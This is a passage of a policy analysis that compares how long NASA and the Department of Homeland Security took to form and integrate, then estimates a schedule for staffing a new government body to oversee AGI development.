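Vanguard was the easiest transfer. Eisenhower moved it to NASA by executive order on the day the agency opened, and NASA immediately delegated its management back to the Naval Research Laboratory, where the team worked. The team members formally became NASA employees on 30 November, but they kept their titles, grades and salaries and stayed in the Navy's buildings. Rosholt counts 148 people in this move, while NASA gives 158 for the whole project, including scientists from other parts of the laboratory.

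### The Army's rocket group

The Army was much less willing to cooperate. In mid-October 1958 Glennan asked it for the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in Pasadena, California, and about half of von Braun's division at Huntsville, Alabama. Together these two groups had produced Explorer I. Without them, NASA would have to rely on contractors for its rockets or slowly build its own team.

The Army replied that splitting von Braun's division would ruin it, and that most of the division's work was for weapons the Army needed on the battlefield. It also rallied its allies in Congress and leaked the story to the *Baltimore Sun*. The president's new space council settled on a compromise in December. NASA got the laboratory by taking over the contract with the California Institute of Technology, which continued to employ the staff. The Army kept von Braun's division but agreed to do work for NASA whenever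 its military priorities allowed.

The Army's position weakened in 1959 because of Saturn, a very large rocket that had become the division's main hope for the future. The Army had no military use for such a large rocket, and the Defense Department was planning to give the project to the Air Force. McElroy asked Glennan whether NASA still wanted von Braun's division, and on 21 October Eisenhower approved transferring both the division and Saturn to NASA. The Army had kept the division for a year and gave it up only when it was about to lose Saturn.

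Even though everyone agreed, the transfer took another 254 days. The president's power to move organisations without waiting for Congress had lapsed at the end of 1958, so a transfer plan now had to sit before Congress for 60 days, and Congress did not meet until January. The House voted for a resolution to shorten the wait, but the Senate was debating civil rights and never took it up. NASA gained legal control of Saturn in mid-March 1960, and the staff transferred on 1 July.

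The practical work took up much of the same period. Von Braun's division relied on the surrounding Army base for accounting, security, maintenance, purchasing and other services, which required the equivalent of 1,347 full-time staff. NASA had to set up its own versions of these services before the division could move. It set a limit of 1,200 support posts and got permission to fill 370 of them in advance. The plan covered about 4,000 people from the division, of whom the Army could keep up to 350, and up to 815 more from elsewhere on the base. Rosholt thought the job was in many ways harder than starting from scratch.

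NACA became NASA in 64 days because it was already a complete organisation with its own payroll and offices. The Atomic Energy Commission's takeover likewise took only seven weeks because the contractors stayed in place. Separating von Braun's group from the Army took about four times as long as converting NACA. A government that wanted only the AI researchers of a large technology company might face the same problem, because the researchers may depend on the rest of the company for computing, security and payroll.

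### How quickly did NASA grow?

NASA's own staff grew by only 9 percent in its first six months. The table also shows the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's contractor staff, using figures from NASA and Rosholt.

| Date | NASA's own staff | Jet Propulsion Laboratory staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 1958 | 7,966 | Still under the Army |
| 31 December 1958 | 8,420 | About 2,300 |
| 31 March 1959 | 8,685 | 2,450 |
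| July 1960 (planned in 1959) | 9,988 | |

The 1959 plan did not account for von Braun's group. By the end of 1960 the group's new home, the Marshall Space Flight Center, was NASA's largest centre and had a third of the agency's staff. NASA made its biggest gain in rocket expertise nearly two years after it opened, by taking over another existing organisation.

NASA's budget grew faster than its staff. NACA and NASA together had about $339 million in the fiscal year that ended in June 1959, and the budget roughly doubled in each of the next four years. By the mid-1960s NASA had more than 30,000 employees and a budget of about $5 billion a year, most of which it spent through contractors.

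The merged parts took longer to integrate. NASA reorganised its headquarters in December 1959, November 1961 and November 1963. James Webb, who succeeded Glennan in 1961, wrote in a foreword to Rosholt's history that he had deliberately kept the structure fluid while he assessed his senior managers, and that NASA was ready to adopt a lasting structure by November 1963. If that date marks integration, NASA reached it about six years after Sputnik.

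### Which result shows that NASA could do its job?

NASA put the weather satellite Vanguard II into orbit on 17 February 1959, 501 days after Sputnik. One could date NASA's working capacity as early as that launch, but the Vanguard team had belonged to NASA for only eleven weeks and was finishing a project it had begun under the Navy.

Project Mercury, the programme to put an American in space, is a better test. NACA engineers had studied the problem before NASA opened, but NASA organised the project in its first week and made the main decisions. It invited companies to bid for the capsule in November 1958, chose McDonnell Aircraft in January 1959 and selected seven astronauts that April. Shepard flew on 5 May 1961, on a Redstone rocket from von Braun's group, which had joined NASA ten months earlier. The flight relied on both NACA's engineers and the Army's rocket builders, which shows that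 the merged agency could carry out a major project of its own.

NASA came close to losing Project Mercury just before it succeeded. When Webb took office in February 1961, President Kennedy's advisers had given him a report criticising the space programme, and some scientists doubted that Mercury should continue. Dryden, who had been running the agency until then, had not heard whether he would keep his job.

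Shepard's flight lasted only 15 minutes and did not reach orbit. Mercury's stated aim was orbital flight, which John Glenn achieved on 20 February 1962, 1,600 days after Sputnik. The Soviet Union had already put the first person in space and in orbit when Yuri Gagarin circled the Earth on 12 April 1961. If the purpose of creating NASA was to put a person in space first, then A in the timing inequality was 1,286 days, and R + B, measured to Shepard's flight, was 1,309. NASA was 23 days late, or about ten months late if the test is orbital flight.

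The Air Force had its own plan, called Man-in-Space-Soonest, which might have been faster than creating a new agency. According to *Birth of NASA*, in July 1958 the Air Force offered to orbit a man by June 1960 for $106.6 million, which would have beaten Gagarin by ten months. ARPA's director told it to expect no more than $50 million that year, and the Air Force estimated that this would delay the flight to late 1961 or early 1962. Glenn flew within that window under NASA, so money may have mattered as much as who was in charge. The June 1960 date is weak evidence that the United States lost the race because it created NASA, since the Air Force was competing for the work and its Atlas rocket was still unproven.

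The Moon landing gives a lead time of 4,307 days, more than three times the lead time for Shepard's flight. Much of the difference comes from the choice of goal, because NASA did not have the task of landing on the Moon when it opened. In mid-1959 Glennan was still looking for a rationale for spending $1 billion a year on space, and he never found one that the administration and Congress would both support. On 25 May 1961, Kennedy asked Congress to back a Moon landing. In his published diary, *The Birth of NASA*, Glennan (1993) recalls worrying in 1963 about the "crash" nature of the Apollo programme, although he later praised how his successors managed it.

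Shepard's flight is therefore the better measure of how long the institution took to start working, while the Moon landing mostly measures how hard the task was. Which is more relevant to AGI depends on what a government wants its new body to do. An agency that directs researchers who are already close to success might need only to reach the stage NASA had reached by 1961. If the agency had to do something nobody yet knew how to do, the time from Kennedy's request to the landing would be a closer comparison. That took just over eight years, and NASA already had its laboratories, rocket group and astronauts at the start.

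## How long did the Department of Homeland Security take after September 2001?

The Department of Homeland Security opened on 1 March 2003, 536 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It took longer to open than NASA, and only 23 days longer than the Atomic Energy Commission. It is less clear when the department could do its job. It responded badly to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, credits it with having its key operations in place by September 2011, but the department has never become integrated.

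| Date | Event | Milestone | Days after the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2001 | Hijackers attack New York and Washington | Trigger | 0 |
| 8 October 2001 | President Bush creates the Office of Homeland Security | | 27 |
| 11 October 2001 | Senator Joseph Lieberman introduces a bill for a department | | 30 |
| 6 June 2002 | Bush proposes a department | Formal proposal | 268 |
| 25 November 2002 | Bush signs the Homeland Security Act | Law | 440 |
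| 24 January 2003 | The Act takes effect and the first secretary takes office | | 500 |
| 1 March 2003 | Most of the agencies transfer | Opening | 536 |
| 30 September 2003 | The last transfers finish | | 749 |
| 29 August 2005 | Hurricane Katrina strikes the Gulf Coast | | 1,448 |
| September 2011 | Key operations are in place | Working capacity, late date | about 3,650 |

The department legally existed from 24 January 2003, but it did not take charge of most of its staff until 1 March, so the later date counts as the opening. The table uses Bush's proposal, on day 268, as the formal proposal because it led to the bill that became law. Lieberman's bill, on day 30, could also count.

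### Why Bush started with an office

President Bush created the first new body, an Office of Homeland Security in the White House, less than a month after the attacks. He set it up by executive order and chose Tom Ridge, a former governor of Pennsylvania, to run it. The Homeland Security Digital Library's *Homeland Security Act of 2002* dates Ridge's appointment to eleven days after the attacks. The office could coordinate the agencies that guarded borders, airports and ports, but those agencies still reported to their own departments.

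Lieberman, a Democrat, wanted a cabinet secretary with direct control of the agencies. The White House opposed this for months. Its spokesmen argued that Ridge already had enough authority because he saw the president often (three or more times a day, according to a Wilson Center account). They also thought an adviser inside the White House could move faster than an official who had to answer to Congress. Mitch Daniels, the budget director, said a department would put the war on terrorism in the hands of "a committee of 535 people".

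Ridge's access to the president got him little cooperation. The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security*, a 2005 report on how the department was set up, collects newspaper accounts of his difficulties. Other officials resisted his plans to combine border agencies and to share intelligence with states and cities. The Pentagon suspended air patrols over New York without consulting him, and the attorney general announced a possible threat to banks on his own. Ridge denied that he was losing influence.

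Ridge also refused to testify to Congress, saying he was a presidential adviser. Members of both parties objected, and his refusal to appear before one House subcommittee put funding for the president's own offices at risk. On 11 April 2002, Daniels told a Senate committee that Bush might want a department after all. Twelve days later, Daniels, Ridge and two other senior White House officials began drafting a plan.

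Electoral politics may have mattered as much as Ridge's troubles. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Homeland Security Hash*, the administration still disliked the idea of a department but felt it could not let Senate Democrats lead on homeland security before the November elections. *Crisis Bureaucracy* (Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast, 2006) suggests another motive, arguing that presidents have used reorganisations to gain more control over agencies, including over work that has little to do with a reorganisation's stated purpose. These explanations are compatible, and all of them concern power within the government rather than new information about terrorists.

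This delay counts as recognition in the timing inequality, although everyone in Washington already accepted on 12 September 2001 that terrorism was dangerous. The decision to build a department took until the spring of 2002, and exactly half of the 536 days had passed when Bush announced it. A government worried about AGI could likewise spend months relying on a coordinating group such as Trump's Super Intelligence Force, whose members may be just as reluctant to give up their authority.

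### The dispute over job protections

House leaders in both parties agreed on a fast route through the committees, and the House passed a bill by 295 votes to 132 on 26 July 2002, 38 days after receiving Bush's draft. The Senate put off its debate until September and worked from Lieberman's version, which moved largely the same agencies into the department.

The two sides disagreed most about how the department would manage its employees. Bush wanted broad freedom to write new rules, while Lieberman's version kept employees' existing civil service protections and their right to bargain through unions. The issue mattered because 17 unions represented about 46,000 of the department's expected 170,000 employees. The administration said it needed flexibility to respond to threats. Opponents saw no reason why a customs inspector should lose existing job protections by moving to a new department.

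On 23 September Bush said he could accept a version by Senator Phil Gramm, a Republican, but nothing less. Senator Ben Nelson, a Democrat, offered a compromise on personnel rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security* (2003), a history of the bill, records that by 26 September the Senate had failed four times to end debate on Lieberman's version. On 1 October the Senate also failed to end debate on Gramm's version, and the bill stalled until after the elections.

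The Republicans won control of both houses for the next Congress. When members returned on 12 November, the House Republican leader introduced a new bill that gave Bush many of the personnel powers he had asked for. The House passed it the next day by 299 to 121, and the Senate passed it on 19 November by 90 to 9. The Senate margin suggests that few senators had objected to the department itself.

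The Senate began debating the bill on 3 September and passed it 77 days later. If it had passed the bill on the first day, and every later step had taken as long as it did, the department would have opened 459 days after the attacks instead of 536. The dispute therefore delayed the department by at most 77 days, much less than the White House's reluctance to propose one did.

After winning the argument, the administration still had to build a working personnel system. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal employment policy, hoped to have it running by 1 June 2003. It had to reconcile 15 basic pay systems, 10 hiring methods and 19 ways of managing performance. A team of designers produced 52 options that summer, but managers and unions could not narrow them down. The department published draft rules in February 2004, and talks stalled that August. The final rules were still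 unpublished at the start of 2005, more than two years after the Act.

### Ninety-six days from law to opening

The transition started well before the law passed, when Bush set up a planning office for it within the budget office in June 2002. He sent Congress his reorganisation plan on the day he signed the Act, and the plan took effect without a vote. The Senate received Ridge's nomination as secretary on 7 January 2003 and confirmed him 15 days later by 94 votes to 0.

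On 1 March the department took over most of its agencies, including the Customs Service, the Coast Guard, the Secret Service and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). GAO counts 22 agencies in the merger, while the Congressional Research Service counts about three dozen agencies and programmes. In *Statement of Richard L. Skinner* (2005), the department's acting inspector general called the merger the largest reorganisation of the federal government in more than half a century.

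Most of the staff kept their existing jobs, as in 1947 and 1958. The new part was the headquarters, which was in poor shape. A plan to lease offices in northern Virginia fell through, so the department moved into a run-down Navy complex several miles from the rest of official Washington. Senior officials had to share desks in what the *Washington Post*, quoted by OODA Loop, called a "gulag-like" hangar.

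The department had little money of its own at first. Congress had funded most of the government at the previous year's level, and it let Ridge transfer up to about $500 million from the agencies he was taking over. In September 2003 the *Post* reported money shortages and turf battles at the department. Officials had made emergency cuts to port security and air marshals, which Congress then overruled. But the paper also reported that the agencies were still making progress on their own missions.

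The first deputy secretary left within a year. By the end of 2004, Ridge, his second deputy, the head of intelligence and the inspector general had all left or announced that they were leaving, and no successor had been nominated for any of these posts.

In March 2004 Donald Kettl, a professor of public administration, gave the department a C+ for its first year. Its lowest mark was a C, for coordination with state and local governments. Kettl thought the department was weakest at the kind of coordination it was meant to improve, and that some things had become worse since it opened.

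### Fifty-five thousand screeners in a year

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) was the only large part of the department that had to hire almost all its staff from scratch. Before the attacks, airlines paid private companies to screen passengers. On 19 November 2001, 69 days after the attacks, Bush signed a law that created the TSA inside the Department of Transportation. The law gave the agency one year to put federal screeners in almost every commercial airport. It also let the agency set the screeners' pay and working conditions outside the usual civil service rules.

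The TSA met the deadline of 19 November 2002. By then, 434 days after the attacks, it had hired about 55,000 screeners for more than 400 airports. The Senate passed the Homeland Security bill the same day, so the TSA had reached working capacity in passenger screening before the law creating its future department was signed. It also had to check all luggage for explosives by the end of 2002, but the Homeland Security Act allowed some airports up to another year.

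Hiring screeners quickly was expensive. The TSA hired a contractor, NCS Pearson, to recruit and test applicants, and the contract's cost rose from about $104 million to about $741 million in less than a year, or more than $13,000 for each screener. The TSA needed far more screeners than it had planned for, and it changed its mind about where to test them, so the contractor set up temporary assessment centres in hotels. Federal auditors later questioned about $300 million of the spending.

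The TSA also could not finish background checks as fast as it hired, and it let many airport screeners start work before their checks were complete. By mid-2003 it had dismissed more than 1,200 of them, about 2 percent of the workforce, after the checks turned up problems, including some criminal convictions.

The inspector general's March 2004 review listed the aviation security law among the department's greatest challenges, citing tight deadlines, a shortage of trained staff and late technology. Kettl's assessment was somewhat more favorable. He gave aviation security a B−, tied for his highest grade.

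The TSA shows that a government can build a very large workforce within a year if it has a firm deadline and accepts waste. This lesson applies poorly to an institution that directs AGI development. The law required new screeners to have only 40 hours of classroom instruction and 60 hours of on-the-job training, so the TSA could recruit from most of the adult population. Few people can train an advanced AI model, and most of them already have well-paid jobs. Letting people start before their background checks were complete would also be riskier at an AGI laboratory, where a single spy could copy the most valuable secrets.

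### Hurricane Katrina

It is difficult to say when the department became able to prevent terrorism, because an attack that never happens leaves no record. Its response to disasters is a clearer test of whether it could do its job. A presidential directive in February 2003 had made the secretary the principal federal official for managing domestic emergencies, and FEMA, previously an independent agency, was now part of the department.

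Hurricane Katrina struck on 29 August 2005, 30 months after the department opened. The levees protecting New Orleans failed and most of the city flooded. Thousands of people waited for days in a stadium and a convention centre without enough food, water or transport. The *Washington Post*, quoted by the partisan blog Daily Kos (2005), called the hurricane the department's "first significant test" and concluded that its preparedness had been more of a slogan than a mission.

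The merger may have weakened FEMA. Its director had reported to the president, but after 2003 its head was one of several under secretaries in a department that Congress had created to fight terrorism. During the 2002 debate on the bill, critics warned that tasks unrelated to terrorism might not get enough resources in the new department, and the House rejected an amendment that would have kept FEMA independent. *The Disaster after 9/11*, an article in a homeland security journal, argues more broadly that the merger produced an understaffed and underfunded organisation and displaced the missions of the agencies inside it.

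The other reading is that much of the disaster had little to do with the merger. The Army Corps of Engineers, which has never belonged to the department, had designed and built the levees. City and state officials were responsible for the evacuation and ordered it late. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, had little experience in emergency management before he joined the agency, and a president could have appointed him to an independent FEMA just as easily. FEMA was still independent in 1992, when its response to Hurricane Andrew also drew severe criticism.

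The Coast Guard complicates both readings. It joined the department on the same day as FEMA and rescued tens of thousands of people after Katrina, so joining clearly did not cripple every agency. But the Homeland Security Act kept it as a distinct service with its own command, so its success may also show the advantage of being merged as little as possible.

Katrina showed that four years after the attacks, the department still could not manage a major emergency well, despite having legal responsibility for it. It is harder to tell how much of the failure came from the merger, because there is no way to observe how an independent FEMA would have handled the same hurricane. The merger probably made things worse by distracting senior officials and putting another layer between FEMA and the president, but a storm that breached the levees would have been hard for any agency to handle.

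FEMA still has problems that moving it out of the department would not solve. A GAO director told Congress that more than 30 federal bodies share responsibility for disaster recovery (Currie 2025, *Department of Homeland Security*). At the start of fiscal year 2022, FEMA was about 35 percent short of the staff it needed. When Hurricane Milton approached in October 2024, only 9 percent of its disaster workforce was available because the rest were dealing with other disasters.

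GAO's *DHS Management* reports that the department had put its key homeland security operations in place by September 2011, which is the latest reasonable date for working capacity. Some of those operations had started much earlier. The department as a whole probably reached working capacity between 2005 and 2011, though parts such as the Coast Guard had never lost it.

### More than twenty years of integration

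In January 2003, before most of the agencies had moved, GAO added the department to its list of government activities that are especially vulnerable to waste, mismanagement or failure. The listing was therefore a warning about how hard the merger would be. GAO has narrowed it as the department has improved.

| Year | What GAO's listing covered |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Turning 22 agencies into one department |
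| 2013 | Acquisition, information technology (IT), financial management and staffing |
| 2023 | IT and financial management |
| 2025 | IT and financial management, with federal disaster assistance as a separate new entry |

Progress between these dates was uneven. GAO had set 30 outcomes for the department to achieve, and *GAO High-Risk Management*, DHS's own account, says the department had fully or mostly achieved about 60 percent of them by 2016. Yet in 2018 DHS had the lowest employee engagement scores of any large federal agency.

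The personnel computer systems show how slowly a merger can proceed after the new body opens. The department began a project in 2003 to replace its agencies' separate systems for hiring, training, payroll and other personnel work. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2025) describes what happened next:

- By 2010 the project had made little progress, partly because the agencies inside the department would not commit to it.
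- In 2011 the department set 15 goals and planned 77 projects to meet them, almost all due by the end of 2015.
- By 2020 it had met three of the goals, and it replaced all 15 with five new ones.
- In 2022 it moved on to two goals, which were still in draft in April 2025.

The department spent at least $262 million between 2005 and 2023 trying to consolidate its personnel systems. It still uses more than 80 separate personnel systems and tools, and it has said that its disjointed hiring process limits how many trained people it can send to emergencies. In November 2022 it launched a single training system that was supposed to replace ten others, but only headquarters and three of the department's nine main agencies used it. The system failed in May 2023 and lost data because the supplier had set up the backups incorrectly. The department cancelled it a month later.

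The department's financial systems have followed a similar course, and it is no longer trying to integrate them. GAO's *Financial Management Systems* (2026) reports that the department failed to build a single system for all its agencies and switched in fiscal year 2014 to modernising their systems separately. The Coast Guard's new system became fully operational in August 2025. FEMA is still working on a replacement that the department expects to cost $853 million, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement is only starting to buy its software.

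The department is doing better than these findings alone may suggest. Its accounts received a clean audit opinion every year from 2013 to 2024, although its auditor has not yet approved the internal controls behind them. The department aims to have that approval for two consecutive years by November 2029, more than 28 years after the attacks. It also acts on GAO's advice more often than most agencies do. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter sent that July, gives its implementation rate as 86 percent, compared with 77 percent across the government, though 507 recommendations remained open.

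The department's customs officers, airport screeners and Coast Guard crews have kept working throughout this period without common payroll and accounting systems. For AGI, slow integration would matter most if a government merged several AI companies and needed their researchers to share computers, code and security rules, because such a project might depend on common systems from the start.

The department has recently lost some of its management capacity. In October 2025 it dissolved an office that oversaw its major purchases, according to GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026), and some of its programmes lost up to a fifth of their staff.

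## Which steps take the most time?

Politics took up most of the time before the Atomic Energy Commission, NASA and the Department of Homeland Security opened. By the time the president signed the founding law, 70 percent of that time had passed for the Commission and 82 percent for each of the other two. All three needed more than a year after opening to reach working capacity.

| Days after the trigger | Atomic Energy Commission | NASA | Department of Homeland Security |
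|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proposal | 58 | 180 | 268 |
| Law | 360 | 298 | 440 |
| Opening | 513 | 362 | 536 |
| Working capacity | about 980 | 1,309 | between 1,448 and about 3,650 |
| **Length of the main intervals** | | | |
| Longest interval before opening | 302, from proposal to law | 180, from trigger to proposal | 268, from trigger to proposal |
| Opening to working capacity | about 470 | 947 | between about 900 and 3,100 |

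For working capacity, the table uses the Sandstone tests, Alan Shepard's flight and, for the department, the range from Hurricane Katrina to September 2011.

In each case, getting from opening to working capacity took longest. Of the earlier steps, the longest for the Commission was the wait for Congress to pass a law, while for NASA and the department it was the wait for a president to propose them.

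The step from law to opening took only 64 to 153 days, but all three bodies took over existing staff. A body that has to recruit its own people cannot count on opening so quickly. Current figures for hiring and security vetting are a better guide to how long it would need.

### Law and money

From the formal proposal, Congress took 118 days to pass the law creating NASA, 172 for the department and 302 for the Commission. These times cover only proposals that succeeded. Of the 16,601 bills and resolutions in the Congress of 2019 to 2021, 2 percent became law, according to a European Parliamentary Research Service page (2017, later updated). A president's bill after a national shock has much better odds, because that total includes many measures that members never expected to pass.

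A law can create an agency without funding it. The president is supposed to request money in early February for a fiscal year that starts on 1 October, so the process takes about eight months even when it runs on schedule. Congress did not pass all its regular spending bills on time for any fiscal year from 1998 to 2026, and the stopgap laws it passes instead generally bar agencies from starting new activities.

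NASA and the department avoided much of this wait by using money Congress had already approved for older agencies. A founding law can also include its own appropriation. If Congress instead leaves funding to the normal budget, a new body could be delayed by most of a year.

### Senate confirmation

President Trump's nominees had waited an average of 157 days by late February 2026, compared with 78 days in his first term, according to *Fewer nominees, easier confirmations* by the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service. These figures are unofficial and cover executive nominees of every rank.

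The average rose even though the Senate had changed its rules in September 2025 so that it could confirm a group of nominees in one vote. The change affects only the last step, not the committees' work, according to Brookings' *Will the new Senate rule make it easier for presidents to confirm*. Committees also took longer than the full Senate under President Biden, whose nominees spent an average of 121 days in committee and 70 days waiting for the full Senate, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Understanding Committee and Floor Delays During The Senate Confirmation Process* (2024).

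The Senate can confirm nominees much faster when it wants to. The Partnership for Public Service reported in February 2025 that the first 14 people confirmed in Trump's second term had waited an average of 10.4 days. Markwayne Mullin, a former senator, became secretary of homeland security in 2026 after an 18-day wait, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump slow-rolling Cabinet nominations ahead of midterm elections*. The head of an important new security body would probably wait weeks, while deputies and other senior officials might wait closer to the overall average.

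### Hiring

Federal agencies took an average of 101.2 days to hire someone in fiscal year 2023, four days longer than in 2021, according to FEDmanager's *Dashboard Gives Insight into Federal Government Hiring Timelines*. The Office of Personnel Management's *Time-to-Hire data* come from 24 large agencies, which count the calendar days from when a manager confirms that a post needs filling to the new employee's first day. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024) divides the average into 55 days until the candidate accepts an offer and 46 more until they start.

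The government's goal is to fill a job in 80 days, but the GAO Office of Inspector General found that GAO took about 103 days to fill its own most important types of job in fiscal year 2024.

These averages come from agencies that already have recruiters, job descriptions and pay systems. A new body would have to borrow or create all of these before the 101 days could start. Choosing technical staff may also take longer, because the government's usual screening would be a poor way to choose people to supervise the training of an advanced AI model. According to the Federation of American Scientists, 90 percent of the government's open, competitive job announcements relied only on a résumé review and applicants' own assessments of their skills.

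Agencies can skip much of the usual hiring procedure for technical AI jobs through 2028, but Mahmood (2026) argues in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that finding suitable candidates is harder than selecting among them. His brief, from a think tank that supports the Trump administration, puts the top of the ordinary federal pay scale at $195,200 in 2025. The median software engineer at an AI company earns more than $500,000. A government could therefore hire 300 people in 101 days without getting the people it needed.

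### Top Secret clearance

To get a Top Secret clearance, an applicant fills in forms, investigators check the applicant's background, and officials decide whether to grant the clearance. These three phases took an average of 148 days in January to March 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency group that oversees vetting. The average covers the fastest 90 percent of "High Risk" cases, a category that includes Top Secret clearances. The target is 75 days.

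Clearances have become faster. A year earlier, the comparable average for Top Secret clearances was 206 days, according to a GAO figure in Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*. Comparisons with earlier years are less reliable. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that 86 percent of the timeliness data it analysed for fiscal year 2024 were inaccurate. Much of what the government had told Congress and the public since 2020 understated how long clearances took. Officials told GAO that they had corrected the main error in data from fiscal year 2025 onwards, so that error should not affect the 148-day figure.

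Leaving out the slowest tenth of cases makes a large difference. In April to June 2026, High Risk investigations took an average of 67 days for the fastest 90 percent and 82 days for all cases. The slowest tenth must therefore have averaged about

(82 − 0.9 × 67) ÷ 0.1 = 217 days

for the investigation alone. In a staff of 300, that would be 30 people, and some of them could be the experts the body needed most, because years of living abroad or foreign relatives tend to lengthen an investigation.

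Contractors wait well over the government-wide average, which is brought down by a very large number of military recruits, according to ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026). In September 2026 ClearanceJobs reported that Top Secret clearances at defence contractors took an average of 243 days, counting every case. Applications took 20 of those days, investigations 97 and final decisions 126. A project that kept AI researchers on a company's payroll might face this longer wait.

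Many people can start work before their clearance arrives. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80 percent of workers do not have to wait for a final decision, though only about half of agencies had supplied data. A preliminary decision on a High Risk case took about 24 days. It lets the person begin the job but does not by itself give access to Top Secret material. Moving people who already have clearances is much easier, and takes up to two days within the Department of War.

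### Secure premises

Cleared staff also need rooms where they can handle classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most federal background investigations, also decides whether a contractor's facility may do classified work. It aims to finish that vetting within 14 days in 90 percent of cases and within 30 days in the rest.

These are targets, and they do not include construction. Building or converting a secure office requires soundproofing, alarms, controlled entrances and an official inspection, and the time this takes depends heavily on the building. An AGI project would also need a secure data centre, which would take much more work to build. A government might save time by using a military base, as the Department of Homeland Security did, but a base with spare office space may not have enough electricity for a data centre.

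### Why opponents can slow a new agency

Political scientists argue that new agencies can start slowly and awkwardly because they usually take powers from old ones, and the people who stand to lose those powers have enough influence to shape the law.

Terry Moe argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that an agency's supporters must compromise with people who want it to fail, because a determined minority can block American legislation at many points. The opponents ask for divided authority, slow procedures and room for appeals. Supporters may also add restrictions, because they worry about who will control the agency after the next election.

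Moe's evidence comes from the histories of three regulatory agencies founded in the early 1970s, for consumer products, workplace safety and the environment. For example, business groups could not stop Congress from regulating workplace safety, but the law split the work among three bodies, one for research, one for rules and inspections, and one for appeals.

A common objection is that Moe gives too much weight to an agency's founding. Daniel Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) found that officials at the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture gained considerable independence by building good reputations and outside support over decades. A badly designed agency can recover, but decades is too long for a government that needs it to work within two years.

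Amy Zegart raised a different objection in *Flawed by Design* (1999), arguing that security agencies have fewer organised interest groups around them than regulators do, and that most members of Congress have less reason to care about their structure. The main fights are between the president and existing departments, which all have a stake in how a new agency is set up because security agencies have to work closely together.

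Her evidence comes from the National Security Council, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The Navy fought Truman's plan to unify the armed forces and won a much weaker version. Departments also kept their own intelligence units when Congress created the CIA, which limited how much the new agency could coordinate. Congress did not substantially strengthen the chairman of the Joint Chiefs until 1986.

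Zegart's three agencies all got their legal form from the National Security Act of 1947, so they are closer to one case than to three. Congress also shaped the Act, as members who supported the Marine Corps made sure that it protected the Corps. But the Act is good evidence that disputes between departments can cause delay. Truman asked Congress to unify the armed forces on 19 December 1945 and signed the Act 584 days later, almost twice as long as the atomic energy law took.

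Homeland security fits neither account perfectly. Cohen and colleagues place more weight on domestic politics than Zegart does. They argue that Bush, after opposing a department, proposed one much larger than anyone else had partly because he did not want to lose a fight with Congress. They also argue that the agencies moved into the department were given new security duties without enough new money, which forced them to cut other work that his administration valued less.

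They support this by comparing Bush's plan with earlier proposals and with two older reorganisations under Presidents Franklin Roosevelt and Carter. The timing fits their argument but cannot prove a motive. The Coast Guard would have moved ships from fisheries to port security after September 2001 whichever department it belonged to.

None of these works set out to measure delay, and the explanation fits some cases better than others. NASA's law passed quickly partly because Congress postponed the hardest disputes. The Army had already accepted a new atomic energy commission, and the scientists who held up its bill had no department to protect. Moe's regulators may be a closer comparison for an AGI body than Zegart's postwar agencies. AI companies have a lot of money at stake and can afford to lobby, so the body would probably face organised private interests as well as rival departments.

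### How long do mergers take?

Integration is slow partly because old agencies can keep resisting after the law passes. Before DHS opened, GAO had studied mergers and found that successfully transforming a large organisation can take years, which DHS acknowledges in its own account. GAO's usual estimate at the time was five to seven years.

GAO's merger work relies mostly on experience rather than measurement. On 24 September 2002, with the new department in mind, GAO brought together public and private leaders who had managed large mergers and academics who had studied them. For the follow-up report, *Results-Oriented Cultures* (2003), GAO staff interviewed some of the participants and other experts and reviewed the literature. People who have run mergers know which steps take the most time, but a group chosen for its useful lessons is likely to include more successes than failures.

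NASA fits the estimate if its reorganisation in November 1963 marks integration, because that came just over five years after it opened. The department does not fit, because it passed seven years in March 2010 and still runs separate personnel and financial systems.

### A schedule for 300 cleared staff

To see how the current figures combine, suppose the president proposes a technical body to oversee AGI development. Its director needs Senate confirmation, its 300 staff need Top Secret clearances, and it inherits no staff from existing agencies. The estimate runs from the formal proposal until a typical recruit has a clearance and can start work. That point is close to the body's opening but well before it reaches working capacity.

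The schedule uses the median of the three main cases for the law (172 days) and the averages for confirmation, hiring and clearance. It assumes that the founding law includes funding and that the director takes office before recruitment begins.

| Step | Length in days | Starts on day | Ends on day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress passes the law | 172 | 0 | 172 |
| The Senate confirms the director | 157 | 172 | 329 |
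| The body recruits staff, until they accept offers | 55 | 329 | 384 |
| Investigators and officials clear the recruits | 148 | 384 | 532 |
| Recruits leave their old jobs and complete paperwork | 46 | 384 | 430 |
| The body prepares secure premises | up to 360 | 172 | 532 |

The longest chain of dependent steps takes 172 + 157 + 55 + 148 = 532 days. The 46 days between accepting an offer and starting work do not add to the total, because recruits can give notice while investigators check their backgrounds. Preparing premises adds time only if it takes more than 360 days after the president signs the law.

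Removing one step at a time gives these totals:

| Change | Days from proposal to staff in place |
|---|---|
| Every step applies | 532 |
| No new law | 360 |
| No Senate confirmation | 375 |
| No clearances | 430 |
| None of the three | 101 |

Creating the body without legislation saves the most time. A president who created it by executive order could probably also choose a director without Senate confirmation, which would bring the total down to 203 days. But an executive order cannot appropriate money or grant powers that only Congress can give, so a body created this way may be unable to give AI companies binding instructions.

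Dropping clearances would save 102 days rather than 148, because recruits would still need 46 days to leave their old jobs. Preliminary clearance decisions would save just as much if new staff could start on unclassified work, because those decisions take only about 24 days and would be finished before recruits left their old jobs.

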